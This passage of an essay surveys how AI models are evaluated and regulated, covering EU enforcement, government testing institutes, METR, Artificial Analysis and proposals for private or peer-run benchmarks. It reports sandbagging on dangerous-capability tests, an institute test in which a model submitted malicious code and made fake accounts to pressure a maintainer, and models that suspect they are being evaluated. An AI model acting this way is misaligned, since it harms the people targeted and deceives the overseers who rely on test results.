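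The EU also has to decide which models are "general-purpose", which raises some of the same questions as defining AGI. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* would combine scores from four areas of cognition, including comprehension and logical reasoning, into a single measure of generality. The result would depend on which abilities are included, as it does with Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability score. These studies are advisory, but the European Commission (2025) says JRC research informed its guidelines on which companies have duties under the Act.

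### Enforcement so far

In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mainly bought itself time. The Act still contains the 10²⁵ threshold.

The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models became enforceable on August 2. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

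*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026) said the rules made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. But a few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) had reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had just 36 staff. The Commission has since been criticised for the pace and resources of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

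So far the public record consists mostly of questions from regulators. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check companies' computing figures and evaluation results. Without such checks, even the computing threshold depends on the companies' honesty. The groups also argue that stricter enforcement would benefit European companies. That may be true, but it gives American companies a reason to doubt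 that the EU would be a neutral examiner.

### Why the JRC's researchers distrust benchmarks

The JRC review covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorts their criticisms of AI benchmarks into nine groups. Most are familiar, such as weak construct validity, gaming, saturation and commercial motives. The less familiar ones include poor documentation of the data, tests that became standard mainly because people kept citing them, and dangers nobody has yet thought to test for.

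Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, is a much more serious problem for regulators than for customers. In a 2024 experiment, researchers told models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, and the models did so while keeping their scores on harmless tests. A company could train a model to do the same to avoid regulation. A holdout set would not detect this, because a model can fail new questions as easily as old ones.

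Safety tests can also mislead regulators because many popular ones correlate closely with general capability, so a company can present a more capable model as a safer one. Medical tests can hide problems too. One system seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was actually detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when X-rays showing drains were excluded. A regulator who saw only the original score might have approved the system for untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

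The review doesn't show how common these faults are, because its researchers began with Raji and colleagues' museum paper, followed the citations from there and kept only works that mainly criticised benchmarks. Their conclusions are their own, not the Commission's. But a collection of failures is still useful to a regulator, who mostly needs to know what could go wrong.

The researchers conclude that benchmarks can't be the only or main assurance of safety. They want a standard way to decide whether a test deserves trust, including clear definitions, good documentation and regular updates, but they don't insist on one official set of tests. This seems more practical than writing named benchmarks into law, since OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted less than five months and a law usually takes years to change.

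### Government testers in Britain and the United States

In November 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States each announced a government institute for testing advanced AI, originally called the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. These institutes mainly look for dangers, such as AI helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whereas DARPA tested speech systems it hoped to use.

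Companies at first gave them access voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the American institute in 2024 that covered testing before and after release. Such access is quick to arrange and encourages companies to share technical details, but a tester that depends on it has a reason not to offend the companies.

The British institute has nonetheless published embarrassing results. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It had run the test with internet access and with the model's cybersecurity safeguards disabled, so government testing can itself create risks.

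Even independent government testers face the problem that a model may suspect it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results are less reliable evidence of how it will behave when customers use it.

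Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals by American politicians to give the government much more power. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
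| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

None of the bills had become law as of December 4. Bills lapse when a new Congress takes office in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Their chances may have improved. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres.

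CAISI's place in the Commerce Department matters because the department's job includes promoting American business. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also tested how often the models repeated misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party, but it ran no similar test for misleading claims by American officials. The findings may well have been accurate, but the choice of what to test suited the government that paid for it, much as GDPval's choice of occupations suited OpenAI.

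### India and evaluation sovereignty

Deshmukh (2026) argues in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* that countries without leading AI companies may end up judging AI with tests shaped by American companies, universities and standards bodies. She calls the alternative "evaluation sovereignty", meaning that a country's own institutions can design, check and audit tests that reflect its languages, laws, risks and development goals.

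Her best example is social bias. Research in India has found that models repeat stereotypes about caste and religion that Western fairness tests largely miss. A company's system could pass every fairness test popular in America and still treat people in India differently because their surnames suggest a certain caste. Adding more American questions would not fix this, because test writers have to know about a problem before they can test for it.

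The argument is less convincing for technical abilities. A program that runs in California also runs in Delhi, so India would gain little from paying for its own version of every coding test. National tests also make it harder to compare models across borders.

A government might use its own tests to protect itself as well as its citizens. It could mark an accurate answer about a disputed election as wrong, or choose subjects in which local companies do well. Deshmukh raises a similar concern that China could export its ideology and biases through its own benchmarks. She proposes independent bodies that regularly update their guidelines with help from industry and universities. This would help, provided that neither the government nor the companies could choose all the members.

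Enforcing a test is also harder than writing one. Deshmukh points out that American companies keep the inner workings of their best models closed, so foreign regulators must rely on company disclosures or outside audits. A country with a large market can demand more access as a condition of sale, but if a small one does, companies might not release their models there.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in California, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. It introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Skilled people do a set of tasks while METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

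P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 12 hours and completes 80% of the tasks that take a person 70 minutes. Then β is about 0.6, and the curve predicts that it will complete about two-thirds of four-hour tasks. The horizon refers to the person's working time, so the model might finish a 12-hour task in a few minutes.

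METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That implies an average doubling time of 4.2 months over the whole period, so progress seems to have sped up, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

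METR's measure has an advantage over a percentage score because it has no fixed maximum and its unit means something outside the test. But it still measures performance on particular tasks, mostly in software. This focus is reasonable because METR wants to know whether AI can speed up AI research, which is largely programming and experiments. Software tasks are also easy to score, and skilled programmers are fairly easy to hire for comparison.

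METR's independence therefore helps against exaggeration but does much less to make its tests match real jobs. A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can do 27 hours of a nurse's or a manager's work. Even in programming, such a model might save an experienced employee less time than the figure suggests, because employees usually know their colleagues and their company's code, while the people METR hires start without that background.

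Longer tasks also make the measure expensive. At $100 an hour, three human attempts at each of fifty 27-hour tasks would cost $405,000. METR reports that models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, and the next set of tasks will have to be longer or harder to score.

Donations pay for most of METR's work. It has accepted free access and computing credits from AI companies but not payment for its evaluations. It can test a released model much as a customer could, but needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased one or examine internal safety practices. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) shows the value of deeper access. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, but mainly because their abilities were limited.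 It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic had also shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have learned this from benchmark scores. METR was free to publish a critical judgement, but Anthropic could refuse it access next time unless the law guaranteed that access.

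### Artificial Analysis and the tests it borrows

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for developers and businesses, needs much less cooperation. It buys ordinary access to models, runs the same tests on each one and reports their scores, speeds and prices. Companies can't keep a weak result out of its rankings by leaving it out of a launch announcement.

It earns money from subscriptions and private testing and, like Arena, sells services to some of the AI developers it ranks. It says that nobody can pay for a place in the public rankings, and anyone can check much of its work by running the public tests.

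Artificial Analysis's independence is also limited because others wrote many of the tests it uses. Version 4 of its Intelligence Index, released in January 2026, averaged results from ten evaluations in four equally weighted groups: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. The evaluations included GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and a version of OpenAI's GDPval. Artificial Analysis decided how to combine the tests and tested every model under the same conditions. But the index inherited errors in the questions and, through GDPval, OpenAI's view of what counts as valuable work.

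An independent evaluator would have more control if it wrote new tests, but this is difficult. Lambert (2026) says in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much better how to raise scores than anyone knows how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. An evaluator with a small budget also has to keep up with companies that can spend far more on passing its tests.

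### Repairing and protecting the questions

Some reformers would keep today's benchmarks and make their faults visible. Ganhotra wants an audit trail for every leaderboard and for companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for the previous model. It gave no results for competitors and didn't explain what was in the test, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the gain was useful.

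An audit trail would help most with careless or broken tests, and with one, customers would have learned about the problems with SWE-bench Verified much earlier. Auditing takes a lot of expert time, since five engineers reviewed each task that OpenAI flagged in SWE-Bench Pro. A company that audits its own test also has a reason to look harder for faults that lowered its score than for those that raised it. Even a flawless audit wouldn't show customers whether coding deserved so much attention.

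Leaks need a different solution. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proposes keeping a benchmark's content private but publishing its design, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The owner of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, likewise keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST has long tested face recognition with photographs that it withholds from the companies.

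Truong and colleagues also draw on economic theory to explain why secrecy can improve behaviour. If a company doesn't know whether mathematics or law will count for more, it has a reason to improve at both. In the model they cite, secrecy works best when the company dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the examiner does.

Their definition of private content goes too far, however, because it includes the formula for combining the answers into a score. A test's owner could use a secret formula to favour one company without anyone noticing. The owner could instead publish several possible formulas in advance and pick one at random after the models have been submitted. Companies still would not know which formula to prepare for, and the owner would be less able to choose one that suits a particular company.

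AI tests are also harder to keep secret than school exams, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can record every question, while a student remembers only a few. To prevent this, the examiner must run the model on computers the company doesn't control, and companies would worry about someone stealing the model.

### Sharing control of the exam

Wohnig and colleagues propose a supervised exam that no single organisation controls. Under their principles, every model would take unseen questions in a sealed environment, and the organisers would publish old questions and replace them with new ones. The prototype, PeerBench, lets outside contributors write the tests. Before using a test, a contributor submits a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that others can later check that nobody changed the questions. At least three reviewers then rate it from −1 to 2, and PeerBench calculates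 its weight:

weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100))

If a contributor with a reputation of 100 submits a test that reviewers rate 1.5, the test gets a weight of 1.35. A test rated −1 gets a weight of zero even if its contributor has a reputation of 200, so a good reputation can't make up for a bad test. Contributors and reviewers would also put down a deposit, which they could lose for cheating.

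PeerBench addresses the concentration of power better than private testing by one company does. But it scores reviewers by how closely their ratings match the consensus, and reviewers can see one another's ratings. A reviewer who finds an error the others missed would therefore lose reputation, at least until the others changed their minds. The prototype also sends questions to the companies' own systems, so it does not yet provide the sealed environment that the principles require.

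Another difficulty is when to hold the exam. Testing every model on the same day makes the comparison fair, but a new model may have to wait months. If companies can instead have their models tested at any time, the questions will differ, and a company may have recorded some of them while testing an earlier model. Wohnig and colleagues want to offer both options. They suggest that an existing neutral body such as NIST could host the exam, funded by entry fees and public money. The governing board would have rotating members from several institutions, though someone would still have to choose those institutions. OpenAI and Microsoft published less detail than this about their AGI panel.

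*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives an economic reason for public funding. Everyone can use a good benchmark, so its maker receives only part of the benefit. If a better test is worth $10 million to society, costs $2 million to make and earns its owner $1 million, no private owner will pay for it. But a company that sells models will pay to influence a test on which its products do well. It has more reason to do so when scores affect market access, which is a warning for the EU.

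Esposito and Zhang also predict from their model that good questions will become more expensive. A question separates the leading models best when its difficulty is close to their ability, and few people can write such questions. As evidence, they report that experts on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than those on the easiest quarter. The data cover over 1,000 professionals but come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts and benefits if customers believe they are scarce. Unsolved problems, such as Erdős's conjectures, also provide very hard questions, and nobody has to write an answer key for them.

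### Better science and wider participation

Secrecy and public money won't help much if nobody understands what the scores mean. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt wants to make benchmarking a science. Quanta Magazine reports that he considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and that he has studied why they produced progress despite their faults. The rankings of models on ImageNet, for example, largely held up on new photographs.

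In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Hardt and two colleagues tried to remove the advantage of models that had already been trained for a test by giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. The rankings on different benchmarks then agreed much more closely, which suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from differences in preparation. The method also offers a way to compare models' potential without finding out what was in their training data.

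The method costs more than an ordinary test, and an outsider can't apply it to a closed model unless the company allows such training. It also measures how well a product might work after equal practice, while most customers, such as hospitals, want to know how well it works as sold. Better measurement could show that a benchmark predicts success at office work, but it can't determine how much office work should count.

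Branford and Kraft want more people to take part in that decision. They call for repeated local evaluations of particular uses, with public venues where affected people can challenge the results. They are sceptical of open voting sites such as Arena. Voters there choose between answers but can't change the rules, and companies can use their unpaid judgements to improve commercial products.

A study described in the JRC review gives some practical support for this. It compared the AI tools that medical practitioners said they needed with the benchmarks available for clinical work. Most benchmarks didn't match those needs, and there were none for the most urgently requested tasks. Asking practitioners before writing the tests would have cost little compared with training a model for the wrong job.

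Participation becomes harder when affected people disagree. Patients may want a medical model to explain every doubt, while busy doctors may want a short answer, and employers may care most about cost. Someone must decide whom to invite and how to settle the dispute. Local evaluations also make models harder to compare, and a small company might not be able to afford a separate process in every country. For some dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, discussing the test questions in public could be harmful. The public could still help decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the design of those tests to specialists.
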